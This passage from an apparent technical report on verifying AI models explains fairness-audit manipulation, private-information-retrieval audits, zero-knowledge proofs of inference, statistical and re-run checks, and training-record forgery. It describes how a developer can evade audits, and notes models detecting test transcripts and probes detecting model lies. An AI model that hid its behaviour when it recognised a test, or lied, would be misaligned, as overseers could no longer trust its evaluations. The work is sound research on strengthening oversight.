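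Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues tested this on American census records, predicting who has a job, and on photographs of celebrities. To play the developer, they applied four published methods for making models fairer, but only to the answers the auditor would see. These methods hid gaps of 10 to 20 points, which was usually all of the unfairness. The researchers then based the error threshold on the most accurate model they could train and increased the audit from 100 questions to 5,000. When the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, the developer could no longer hide any unfairness without exceeding the threshold. In every other case it could still hide some, however many questions the auditor asked. Good models rarely misjudge a smile, so extra mistakes are easy to notice. On harder tasks, even models that haven't been manipulated make more mistakes, so a developer can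 pass off some of its lies as errors.

Choosing the questions more cleverly doesn't help against a developer who changes a large model after the audit but keeps its earlier answers. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove that if the developer's type of model can fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing questions protects better than picking them at random. Random picking gives little protection, because even after the auditor has asked about 10% of each group, the gap between groups can still end up anywhere in a range 1.8 wide, when the full range, from −1 to 1, is 2 wide. Developers also give up little accuracy to evade audits. Godinot's draft thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, finds that choosing the kind of model that is hardest to audit usually lowers accuracy by less than 1%.

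Methods that pick questions adaptively, such as the one in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) for measuring the fairness of language models, can save an auditor many queries. But the savings come from measuring an honest model efficiently, and the auditor shouldn't count on these methods for protection against a deceptive developer.

### Hiding the questions in a larger set

A developer can get away with two changes only because it knows which 400 answers count. The August 2026 protocol of Godinot and colleagues hides this from the developer using *private information retrieval*, a technique for fetching a database entry without the database's owner learning which entry it was.

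For example, say the developer has ten answers in a row and the auditor wants the fourth. The auditor writes down ten numbers, a 1 in the fourth place and 0 everywhere else, and encrypts each so that the developer cannot tell the 1 from the 0s. The encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the developer can multiply each answer by the number in the same place and add up the results. Nine of the products are zero, so the total is the fourth answer, still encrypted, and only the auditor can decrypt it. Because the developer had to use all ten answers, it cannot tell from its own work which one the auditor wanted.

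The audit then goes as follows.

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large set of candidate questions. Either can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions until it represents the people the model serves.
2. The developer runs its model on every candidate, stores the answers and sends the auditor a commitment to them.
3. The auditor secretly draws the real audit set at random from the candidates and includes some verification queries.
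4. The auditor retrieves only those answers, and checks that they come from the database the developer committed to.
5. The auditor computes the gap and compares the verification queries with their known answers.

The developer can still falsify answers at step 2, but it has to do so across the whole candidate set. Suppose it wants to fail the audit with probability at most *δ*. By the paper's Theorem 1, it is enough to change

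(|*d*| − *ε* + *γ*) × *N*_min answers, where *γ* = √(2 ln(4/*δ*) / *n*_min)

Here *d* is the gap on the candidate set, and *N*_min and *n*_min are the sizes of the smaller group in the candidate set and the audit set. The extra term *γ* is a safety margin. The developer doesn't know which questions the auditor will draw, so it has to overcorrect in case the draw is unlucky.

If the 400 balanced questions from the earlier audit are hidden among 2,000 candidates, a developer who wants a 95% chance of passing needs a margin of 0.21. It therefore changes about 220 answers, or 11% of the candidates, compared with 0.5% of the audit set before. (The developer can do this only if the tolerance is at least 0.21, because it can't shrink the gap below zero.) With five verification queries and *q* = 0.8, the chance of detection rises from 2% to 37%.

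If the auditor hides the same 400 questions among 20,000 candidates, the number of answers the developer falsifies rises to about 2,200, but that is still 11% of the set. The larger set hardly improves the chance of detection, which depends on the fraction of answers falsified. It also adds little work for the developer, because altering a stored answer takes almost no effort.

Godinot and colleagues describe the formula as the number of answers a developer is forced to change, but the proof shows only that this many changes are enough. A developer willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could bring the gap on the candidate set just down to the tolerance by changing 10 answers in 2,000, the same 0.5% as before. The formula's margin is also larger than it needs to be. If the model approves about half of each group, a standard approximation gives a 95% chance of passing with a margin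 of about 0.07, which means changing about 4% of answers. Hiding the questions still forces the developer to choose between risking failure and changing more answers than the tolerance requires, but it gives weaker protection than the theorem seems to imply.

The experiments used datasets on credit card defaults, reoffending by criminal defendants (COMPAS) and hate speech on Twitter (HateDay). In each, the developer tried to hide half of its model's gap. The table shows four of the seven set-ups, with 50 verification queries.

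| Dataset and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, hidden audit set | Detection, ordinary | Detection, hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

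The fraction of changed answers doubles in every row because the researchers had the developer remove the whole gap, compared with only half in the ordinary audit. They did this because the safety margin was larger than the tolerance in all seven cases, so the developer could not reach the theorem's target. A different tolerance would have given a different ratio. The method helps little when the gap is tiny and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the data, as in HateDay.

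The cryptography takes little time or bandwidth. With a 128-kibibyte database, which is more than enough for any of these candidate sets, one retrieval takes about a millisecond and 8 kibibytes of traffic, not counting a one-time setup. All 18,225 retrievals for HateDay would take around 20 seconds and 150 megabytes. With an 8-gibibyte database, each retrieval takes 3.6 seconds. The encryption relies on a lattice problem, as do NIST's main post-quantum standards, so the cryptographic weaknesses that came to light in December 2026 probably don't affect it.

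The larger weakness is that the developer sees the candidate set. It could prepare good answers for all 2,000 candidates and treat everyone else as before. The commitment fixes the answers but does not show which model produced them. Running the model on encrypted questions would hide even the candidates from the developer, but Godinot and colleagues consider that too slow and restrictive for now.

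### From yes-or-no decisions to language models

Most of this work concerns classifiers that answer yes or no. The bound on changed answers also applies when a language model gives yes-or-no answers. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies demographic parity to language models' decisions, with several auditors pooling their summary statistics to share the cost of queries. The same reasoning works for any score that averages over separate answers. If a model complies with 6% of 400 dangerous requests and the limit is 5%, the developer has to change four answers to meet it.

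Verification queries are harder to use because a language model can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor has to ask many times and compare the patterns. Such tests are already good at catching resellers who substitute a cheaper model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on facts at the edge of its knowledge, where even its wrong answers are repeatable. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense, with no false alarms in 16 controls. Checking GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the auditor has recorded how the genuine model behaves.

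That record has to come from a copy the auditor trusts. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a similar test that reads only one token (a word or part of a word) per answer and gets the record from the original vendor's service. That works against a reseller, but when the vendor is the suspect, there may be no trusted copy. Cryptographic proofs that bind an answer to one committed model are an alternative.

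Verification queries in an ordinary audit also depend on going unnoticed, and language models make them easier to notice. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had twelve models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It scored them by AUROC, here the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and newer versions from the leading companies did better than older ones. These results suggest that a value of *q* near 1 is optimistic for standard test questions, but they don't determine *q*, since an auditor can copy its questions from real use.

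Secret questions also lose their secrecy with use. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract puzzles, has to send its questions to companies' servers to test their models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) therefore describes 120 of the tasks as only "semi-private", and ARC Prize keeps another 120 fully private for its competition. It requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, and releases a new version of the test about once a year. An adversarial developer might break that agreement and keep the questions, which would then protect the auditor no better than public ones.

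Private information retrieval solves only part of this problem, since the developer still sees every candidate question. It is also best suited to single questions with short answers. Nobody can list the questions beforehand for an AI agent that works for hours, with each step depending on the last.

### What more access would add

An auditor who can't make this work may ask for more queries or for access to the model's internals. In their November 2026 paper, Goyal and colleagues measured how much each helps by training small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probes' access to the model, number of queries and size.

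In tests on 1,650 small classifiers, the number of queries mattered most for measuring a fairness gap. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs.

They also tested whether a probe could tell when a language model's reply was a lie, using four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In this test the model is lying, and the developer may be honest. Access to one layer of the model's internal activity helped more than having many more transcripts. Probes that had only the text and word probabilities of 3,000 transcripts scored an AUROC of 0.90, while probes with 100 transcripts and one internal layer scored 0.92. But even with full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies the probes had not been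 trained on, so an auditor who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect shouldn't rely on the higher figure.

Detecting a dishonest developer was the hardest task for a probe with black-box access. The researchers simulated a developer who receives a question and returns the model's answer to a different, similar one. A probe that saw only yes-or-no answers scored 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or number of queries. This agrees with the proof that a single source can't reveal manipulation, since the probe had no known answers to compare with. Seeing the numerical score behind each decision added 0.08 on average. Access to the model's internal layers added about another 0.11, most of it from the layers nearest the output and the input, bringing the score to about 0.69, which is still far from reliable.

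The developer would also supply the activity from those internal layers. Goyal and colleagues argue that activity across many layers is harder to fake than one answer. This seems right, but their simulated developer sent real activity from the same model on the wrong question, rather than trying to fake it. An auditor who relies on a model's internals therefore needs separate evidence that they come from the model and the question under test.

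## Proving which model gave an answer or a test score

When a developer supplies an answer, or a record of a model's internal activity, the auditor cannot tell from the material itself which model produced it. The developer can prove which model it used with a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof. It first publishes a commitment to its weights. Later it sends an answer with a proof that the committed weights produce this output from the given input, and the auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

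Customers can use the same commitment. Suppose an auditor tests the committed model in March. If a customer in June gets an answer with a proof that it came from the model in that commitment, the customer knows it came from the model the auditor tested. A developer who switches to a cheaper model has to publish a new commitment, which everyone can see, or stop supplying proofs.

The proof is hard to produce because it has to account for every multiplication the model performs, and a model with 7 billion weights performs roughly ten trillion of them to read 2,048 tokens.

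### One layer of a model, step by step

Most language models today are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of similar layers. Each layer takes in a grid of numbers, multiplies it by several matrices of weights, applies a few nonlinear functions, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a full construction for proving such a layer and reuses code from an earlier system called zkLLM.

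**Fixed-point numbers.** The proof uses whole numbers modulo a large prime *p*, where arithmetic wraps around as on a clock. The developer therefore multiplies every weight by a public scale and rounds down. With a scale of 1,000, the weight 0.3728 becomes 372, and −0.25 becomes *p* − 250. The prime has 255 bits, which makes it far larger than any ordinary sum. The proof covers this rounded copy of the model, whose answers differ slightly from the original's.

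**Sumcheck for matrix products.** Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of products. Suppose a layer has inputs 3, 1, 4 and 2 and weights 2, 5, 1 and 3. The developer claims that 3×2 + 1×5 + 4×1 + 2×3 = 21. The sumcheck protocol lets the auditor check this without doing the whole sum, by halving the problem in each round.

1. The developer groups the inputs into the pairs (3, 1) and (4, 2) and draws a straight line through each, so that 3 − 2*t* equals 3 at *t* = 0 and 1 at *t* = 1. It does the same with the weights, multiplies the matching lines and adds the products. This gives (3 − 2*t*)(2 + 3*t*) + (4 − 2*t*)(1 + 2*t*) = 10 + 11*t* − 10*t*², which it sends to the auditor.
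2. The auditor puts in *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, gets 10 and 11, and checks that they add up to 21.
3. The auditor picks a random number, say 3. At *t* = 3 the formula gives −47, which becomes the new claim. The four inputs have shrunk to two (−3 and −2) and so have the weights (11 and 7).
4. They repeat the process. The developer sends (−3 + *t*)(11 − 4*t*), whose values at 0 and 1 are −33 and −14, which add up to −47. The auditor picks 2, and the claim becomes −3.
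5. One input value (−1) and one weight value (3) remain. The auditor needs only these two numbers to check that −1 × 3 = −3.

If the developer had claimed 22, it would have had to send a different formula in the first round. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, and the auditor picks from about 2^255 numbers, so the developer would almost certainly enter the next round with another false claim and fail the check at the end. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the length of the sum, and a sum of 4,096 products takes only 12. To check a whole matrix, the auditor first combines all the entries of the result using random multipliers, so that one sumcheck covers them all.

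**Lookup tables for nonlinear functions.** Exponentials and square roots are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. The developer and auditor instead use a public table that lists each permitted input with its correct output, and the developer shows that every pair it used appears in the table. The auditor picks a random number *r* and merges each pair into a single number, input + *r* × output. The auditor then picks a second random number *β* and checks that

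Σ 1/(*β* + *s*_i) = Σ *m*_j/(*β* + *t*_j)

where the *s*_i are the merged pairs the developer used, the *t*_j are the merged rows of the table, and *m*_j counts how often the developer used row *j*. If it used the first row twice and the third row once, both sides equal 2/(*β* + *t*_1) + 1/(*β* + *t*_3). A made-up pair would add a term on the left that no row can match, except by a tiny fluke. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can prove them.

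The auditor has to build the table, because a developer who built it could substitute a different function. A single table for the exponential would be too big, so Liang and colleagues split each number into digits, look up each digit in its own small table and multiply the results. Softmax, the step that needs exponentials, compares every token with every other token and accounts for 56–64% of the proving time in their measurements of small models.

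**Opening the commitment.** The proof works backwards through the model, starting with a claim about the final score. At each layer, it turns a claim about the layer's output into one claim about its input and another about its weights. The input claim is then the claim about the previous layer's output, and the auditor checks that the two match exactly. The first layer's input is the test text, which the auditor already has. The remaining claims are about the weights, such as the final weight value of 3 in the example, which blends all four original weights.

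The developer settles those claims by opening the commitment. These systems use polynomial commitments, which let the developer prove the value of one blend chosen by the auditor and keep everything else hidden. An ordinary hash wouldn't work because checking it requires the whole file. Liang and colleagues calculate that a false score would pass with probability of about 2^−127.

That figure depends on nobody being able to break the elliptic curve BLS12-381. A developer who could break it could open one commitment to different sets of weights. The weights would still stay hidden, because random numbers mask them in a way that no amount of computing can undo.

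### Commit to the model, then reveal the test

zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, turns this machinery into an audit with a fixed order.

1. The auditor chooses the objective, meaning how to calculate the score, and the range of scores that would pass. The developer turns the model's architecture and the objective into a fixed set of arithmetic checks.
2. The developer commits to its weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
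4. The developer runs the model on them, states the score, and commits to the activations.
5. The developer proves, layer by layer, that the committed weights give this score on these texts.
6. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the score lies in the agreed range.

If the developer saw the texts before committing, it could train the model on them, and the proof would still be valid but the score would be worthless. Fixing the arithmetic in advance also stops the developer from adding a hidden instruction to feign ignorance, since the only input is the text the auditor sent. The auditor also has to choose the objective before seeing any results, so that neither side can pick a flattering one afterwards.

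As with any commitment, this works only if the texts are hard to predict. The developer can reuse its commitment in later audits, but the auditor needs new texts each time.

Liang and colleagues assume that the developer may cheat in any way its computing power allows. They assume the auditor follows the procedure and reports the result truthfully but may try to work out the weights from the proof.

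The same method works for several tests. The basic test measures how well the model predicts a text. Others compare two groups for fairness, check whether the model has memorized a particular document, or score how it treats requests it should refuse. In each test, the auditor supplies the text and the model assigns probabilities to it. A test that has the model write long answers would need a proof covering every token it generated.

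The name zkLLMPoT is misleading. "PoT" stands for "proof of training", and earlier systems with that label prove that a stated learning procedure produced the weights. zkLLMPoT proves only that the finished weights reach a certain score. A developer could have skipped a promised safety step, or trained on data it said it had deleted, and still pass. Leaving training out of the proof also makes the method practical, because the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of training steps.

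For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes the auditor less than half a second. The researchers calculated these times by timing each kind of operation separately, on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, and adding up the results, rather than by timing a complete run. They estimated the times for some of the nonlinear operations from measurements at other sizes. Committing to the weights takes another 138–206 seconds for the smaller models, but the developer has to do it only once per model.

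### The cost of a 1,000-prompt test

The most careful independent measurements come from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, who ran six proof systems in November 2026. With zkLLM, a model with 7 billion weights and a prompt of 2,048 tokens, proving took 47.8 seconds, which was 249 times as long as the plain computation. That is the time for just one of the model's 32 layers. (The ratio implies 0.19 seconds for the plain layer, which is slow for the hardware they used. Against well-tuned software the ratio would be higher.)

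All 32 layers would take about 25.5 minutes. A test with 1,000 such prompts would take about 425 hours, or 18 days, on one graphics processor (GPU), and less than a day on twenty. Halving the prompt to 1,024 tokens cuts the time per layer by only 30%, partly because opening the weights takes almost as long for a short prompt as for a long one.

Some newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system of the same name that proved all 64 layers of a model with 32 billion weights on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. The paper also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a model with 400.7 billion weights, of which the model uses about 16 billion for any one token. The table gives the calculated time for 1,000 prompts on one GPU. The prompts differ in length and the GPUs in speed, so the table shows the progress only roughly.

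| System | Weights in the model | Tokens per prompt | Time per prompt | 1,000 prompts | Keeps the weights secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM, as Xia and colleagues measured it | 7 billion | 2,048 | 25.5 minutes | 425 hours | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT (sum of separate operations) | 13 billion | 512 | 131 seconds | 36 hours | Yes, in the full design |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 26 hours | No |
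| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | 1,024 | 9.2 seconds | 2.6 hours | Yes |

Sable gains speed by using a 31-bit prime, which fits the hardware well, and hash-based commitments instead of elliptic curves. But each proof leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models, or an auditor who may see the weights anyway. FlashProve is also hash-based but hides the weights. By default, each of its proofs checks only the one token that follows the prompt, whereas a Sable proof covers every token of a reply and the point where the reply stops. FlashProve also offers a looser check for whole replies.

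Both systems also require the developer to use a version of the model that works entirely in whole numbers. For the 32-billion-weight model, Sable's version picked the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. On two common benchmarks, the whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, used more precise lookup tables and measured almost no change in perplexity, though the complete layers Wang proved were much smaller. If a developer proves a score for the whole-number version but serves customers the original, the audit has tested a slightly different model.

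Even the slow system is affordable. Solberg's figure implies that renting one GPU costs about $2.50 an hour, so the 425 hours would cost about $1,100, compared with at least $300,000 for the most basic audit in Brundage and colleagues' scheme. For a model a hundred times larger, the cost might be around $100,000 if it grew in proportion to the model's size and the proof still fitted in memory. That is substantial but not absurd for an important claim about a leading model.

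With Sable, proving every answer to every customer would take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answers alone, and no large company would multiply its computing costs that much. It would be cheaper for the developer to commit to a log of its answers and prove only a few that the auditor picks at random. Thirty proofs are usually enough to catch a developer who cheats on 10% of its answers, and zkLLM, at 25.5 minutes per proof, can produce them in less than 13 hours.

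A developer can also shorten the wait by dividing the proof. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) proves groups of layers at the same time on separate processor cores. Neighbouring groups share a commitment to the activations that pass between them, so the developer can't change those activations between one group and the next. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this made proofs up to 4.83 times faster, and dividing the input text as well raised that to 6.84 times.

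### Why published times disagree

zkLLM's designers reported 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Xia and colleagues arrive at almost twice that for a model about half the size. They ran a reworked version of the public code on a different variant of the same GPU, and multiplied the time for one layer by 32. On a consumer graphics card, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, measured 388 seconds for a 7-billion-weight model.

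The biggest discrepancy comes from whether the 803 seconds is counted per token or per pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate that treats it as the time to prove a single token. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove, plus 23 days for commitments. Xia and colleagues divide the same 803 seconds by the 2,048 tokens in the pass and get 0.39 seconds per token. The lower figure is the better guide for an audit, because a single pass can cover all the tokens of an answer that already exists. The developer also needs to commit to the weights only once.

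Hardware and text length also affect the timings. zkGPT, which also proves GPT-2, reports 21.8 seconds, apparently for 32 tokens. Sanjaya and colleagues measured 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens, while running the model took less than a tenth of a second. They used a machine with 192 cores, but the proof stopped getting faster after 16 threads because the cores were waiting for memory. Liang and colleagues found that one of their measurements took up to 70 times as long when other people were using the same GPU.

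An auditor should also ask what the timed code proves. The reworked zkLLM code did not tie its proofs to the values of the weights, so it accepted a proof after someone had changed the weights. Leaving out that check does little harm to a measurement of speed, but it would defeat the purpose of an audit, even if the design on paper were sound. Gong, Liu and Li showed in 2026 that even a valid proof about a model with a great many weights does not establish that the model did a large model's work. This matters more to a customer who paid for a large model than to an auditor, because the auditor's test score still belongs to the committed weights.

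### Statistical signatures

Checks that require less from the developer rely on more assumptions about it. The least demanding one compares the statistical pattern of a service's answers with that of the model it claims to run. Such checks are worth having. *One Token Is Enough* cites earlier work in which a third of the services offering Llama, Meta's open model, deviated from the published weights.

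Honest companies run the same model in slightly different ways, which makes substitution harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that first adjusts the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, to account for these harmless differences. It then counts the answers that the genuine model would still be very unlikely to give. On real services, the test kept false alarms within its set limit for all 26 that were ordinary and honest, and it needed only a few hundred requests, costing a few cents, to detect a company that substituted another model 10% of the time.

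A signature can't show which model gave a particular answer. The method also assumes that the developer can't recognize the auditor's requests and that the auditor has a trusted copy of the genuine model, so it is better suited to auditing resellers of open models than developers with secret weights.

### Proofs that check a random path

In a March 2026 method from Anchuri and colleagues, the developer still commits to its weights in advance but doesn't prove every step of the computation. For each answer, it also commits to all the activations. The auditor picks one number in the output at random and uses the committed weights to recompute it from all the numbers that feed into it. The auditor then picks one of those numbers and does the same, continuing back to the input. Checking isolated points would work less well, because similar models differ very little in their early layers.

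Committing to the activations takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with the 388 seconds they measured for zkLLM on the same machine. The comparison may favor their method, because their commitment covers only 64 token positions, while Xia and colleagues found that zkLLM's code doesn't work for prompts shorter than 1,024 tokens. The gap is still very large. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes and takes 12 milliseconds to check.

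The guarantee assumes that a cheating developer runs some other model and submits that model's real activations. In tests on two closely related versions of Llama 2, the activations differed measurably in every part of the network. The researchers also tried forging activations themselves, and none of their forgeries came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks. This is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks they thought of.

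Anchuri and colleagues say that security against arbitrary cheating is an open problem for language models. Each path goes through one number per layer, so if a developer could confine its tampering to one number in a layer of 4,096, a path would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting it. The auditor would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of finding the tampering. At 3.4 megabytes per path, the proof would take up about 40 gigabytes. The method also reveals the weights and activations along every path, so repeated audits would gradually expose the model.

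The method therefore suits checking a company that might run a cheaper model to save money, but not a developer who needs to falsify only a few answers and can put effort into each.

### Running the model again

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can run it on the same input and compare the answers, but they often differ even when everyone is honest. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order of additions depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference can change the model's choice of one word, and then everything after it changes. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same request, with all deliberate randomness switched off, produced 80 different answers.

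Their method, Token-DiFR, avoids this problem by checking one token at a time. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines all the noise. If the auditor uses the same seed and feeds in the developer's text up to that point, both should pick the same token unless two candidates are nearly tied. For each token, the auditor measures how much lower the developer's choice scores than the auditor's own, and averages this gap over many tokens.

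The two sides agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Within 300 tokens, the test could distinguish a model running at full precision from one whose weights had been cut to 4 bits, with an AUROC above 0.999. The developer does no extra work, and the auditor's check takes less compute than generating the text did, because the model can process a finished text in one pass. Small deviations are harder to detect if the auditor has to allow for different hardware. With one of the models, a slight change in temperature was difficult to detect when the auditor accepted two types of GPU as honest.

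Karvonen and colleagues also describe a variant in which the developer sends compressed fingerprints of the activations. It detects the same loss of precision from only two tokens, but it shows only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it. A developer could write the text itself, run the real model on it, and send genuine fingerprints.

Companies can also prevent the noise. *CoRun* (2026) describes how current serving software makes answers repeatable by keeping the order of additions the same however busy the machine is. *EigenAI* (2026) builds a checking service on this, in which two honest runs match bit for bit and any difference is evidence of a fault or a lie. This removes the margin of tolerance in which a developer could hide small changes, but both sides must use the same software and type of hardware.

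Re-running works only if the developer can't choose the seed, since otherwise it could try many seeds and keep the answer it liked best. More importantly, the auditor's copy of the weights must be the real one. The auditor can check the copy against a published commitment, but a developer with secret weights still has to let somebody hold or run them. If the developer allows this, re-running takes far less compute than a zero-knowledge proof, and the auditor can apply the same idea to the training run that produced the weights. Otherwise, a zero-knowledge proof for a small random sample of answers is the better choice.

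## Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

Repeating an answer shows which weights produced it, but not where the weights came from. Training is also a computation, so the auditor can run a replay check, which means repeating parts of the training and seeing whether the results match the developer's records.

Training usually starts from random weights and proceeds in steps. In each step, the developer's software runs the model on a batch of data, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors on that batch, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce those errors. The new weights depend only on the current weights, the batch, the settings, and some running averages called the optimizer state. An auditor who has all of these can repeat step 50,000 without repeating the 49,999 before it.

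Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a procedure.

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. It also records the settings, which data went into each step, and a hash of those data.
2. After training, the auditor checks that the earliest weights look random.
3. The auditor picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the earlier one, and trains it on the recorded data.
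4. The auditor measures how far the result is from the later checkpoint, and accepts the segment if the distance is within a set tolerance.

The auditor repeats the segments where the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues reasoned that steps in a real training run are small, so an invented record would probably contain an unusually large jump. The scheme needs little extra storage because developers often save a checkpoint after each pass through the data, and saving them that often was enough in the researchers' tests on small image classifiers.

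The auditor has to see the data for every segment it repeats. If it repeats a tenth of each pass over the data, it sees 10% of the data when the developer makes one pass, and about 88% (1 − 0.9^20) when the developer makes 20 passes and shuffles the data each time.

### How close is close enough

Rounding differences usually keep even an honest replay from matching the original exactly, as they do with repeated answers. The error from one step is negligible, but the next step starts from slightly different weights, and the differences grow. Jia and colleagues measured this by training an image classifier twice with the same starting weights and data order. They expressed the error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained from different random starts. The error was about 0.001 after one step and about 0.96 after the full run of 78,000 steps, so the second model ended up almost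 as far from the first as an unrelated model would.

The auditor therefore has to repeat short segments and allow some error. The tolerance must be larger than the honest error but well below the distance between unrelated models, and a dishonest developer can try to keep a false claim within that tolerance. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that later papers found ways to pass the original checks dishonestly, which undermined the assumption that faking a record would take at least as much work as real training.

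In one type of forgery, the developer keeps its real checkpoints but lists different data beside them, chosen because it would have moved the weights in almost the same way. The developer could then deny having trained on copyrighted books, for example. The papers that introduced these forgeries did not compare the forgeries' errors with ordinary rounding errors. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. It trained four small models, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, and recomputed each step ten times to measure the honest error, meaning the error that appears without any forgery. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, forgeries that replaced a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. An auditor who had measured the honest error first would easily catch these forgeries.

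Forgeries that replaced a single example sometimes came much closer. The risk was greatest with bfloat16, a less precise number format that speeds up training but makes honest errors larger. With this format, replacing one example in a batch of 100 sometimes produced an error no larger than the honest one. Developers of large models generally train in low-precision formats, so the 32-bit results may be too optimistic for them. But the forgeries worked much better at some points in training than at others, and a developer who wants to erase an example has to replace it everywhere it appears.

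The tolerance is also hard to set when the auditor and the developer use different hardware. For one small model, repeating a step on the same type of GPU gave errors of around 10^−8. When Suliman and colleagues turned on software settings that fix the order of additions, that error fell to zero, but the error between two types of GPU was around 10^−6. An auditor that set the tolerance by testing only its own GPU could therefore reject an honest developer that used another type.

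Baluta and colleagues argue that the auditor should accept no error, because the original software can repeat a calculation exactly on the original hardware. Suliman and colleagues consider this unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable. A large developer probably still has the chips it trained on, so its auditor could reasonably demand an exact match, but would then be relying on the developer's machines.

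### Proving the true history

Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who has copied a finished model lacks the records of its training, and the scheme succeeds if forging those records takes at least as much work as training the model honestly.

The problem is harder when the auditor suspects the developer itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calls this problem proof of training transcript. The developer has to convince the auditor that one transcript, consisting of the settings, the data in order, and the checkpoints, and no other, describes how it made the model.

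A dishonest developer knows the true transcript and can alter it, which is easier than inventing one. It may also be willing to spend more than a thief would. Stealing a model is pointless if faking its training records costs as much as training it, but a government that wants to hide a forbidden model might be willing to pay for two training runs. Shavit therefore judges a scheme by how much computing the check and a successful forgery would each take. In 2023 no scheme had a proven figure for the computing a forgery would take.

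Shavit suggests that the developer commit to its settings and data at the start of training, before the final weights are known, so that it can't tailor a false list of data to fit them. The developer should also generate its starting weights from a short seed, using a public random-number generator. Otherwise it could present weights from an undeclared run as a random start. The auditor can also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

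The developer will not want the auditor to read the transcript. Shavit's solution is a small cluster of chips that both sides trust, cut off from outside networks. The developer first gives the auditor only hashes of the weights and data, and later loads the weights and data themselves into the cluster. The cluster compares them with the hashes, repeats the chosen segments, and reports whether they passed. This keeps the transcript private, but the cluster needs hardware similar enough to the developer's for the results to match. The developer also has to store every checkpoint until the auditor has finished, and each one can take up terabytes.

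### Testing what the model remembers

Choi and colleagues study a data-only version of the problem, which they call proof of training data. Their definition requires that an honest developer pass and that any false dataset a developer could feasibly construct fail, both with high probability. They offer practical tests but do not claim to have proved that these meet the definition.

The developer first ties the start of training to the dataset. It hashes every item, then hashes all those hashes together with a number of its choice to get a seed. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single letter in one document changes the seed, so a false dataset would produce the wrong starting weights and an unrelated data order. The developer also can't order the data to push the weights in a chosen direction.

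The auditor can then test the checkpoints without retraining anything. A model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For each checkpoint, the auditor measures how much the advantage on a given text has grown since the previous checkpoint. The advantage should have grown most for the texts the developer claims to have used between the two checkpoints.

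For example, suppose the auditor samples 100 texts from that part of the developer's list. If the developer trained in some other order, the advantage would have grown by more than the dataset's median for about 50 of them. The chance of getting 70 or more would be about 1 in 25,000, so getting that many is strong evidence for the claimed order.

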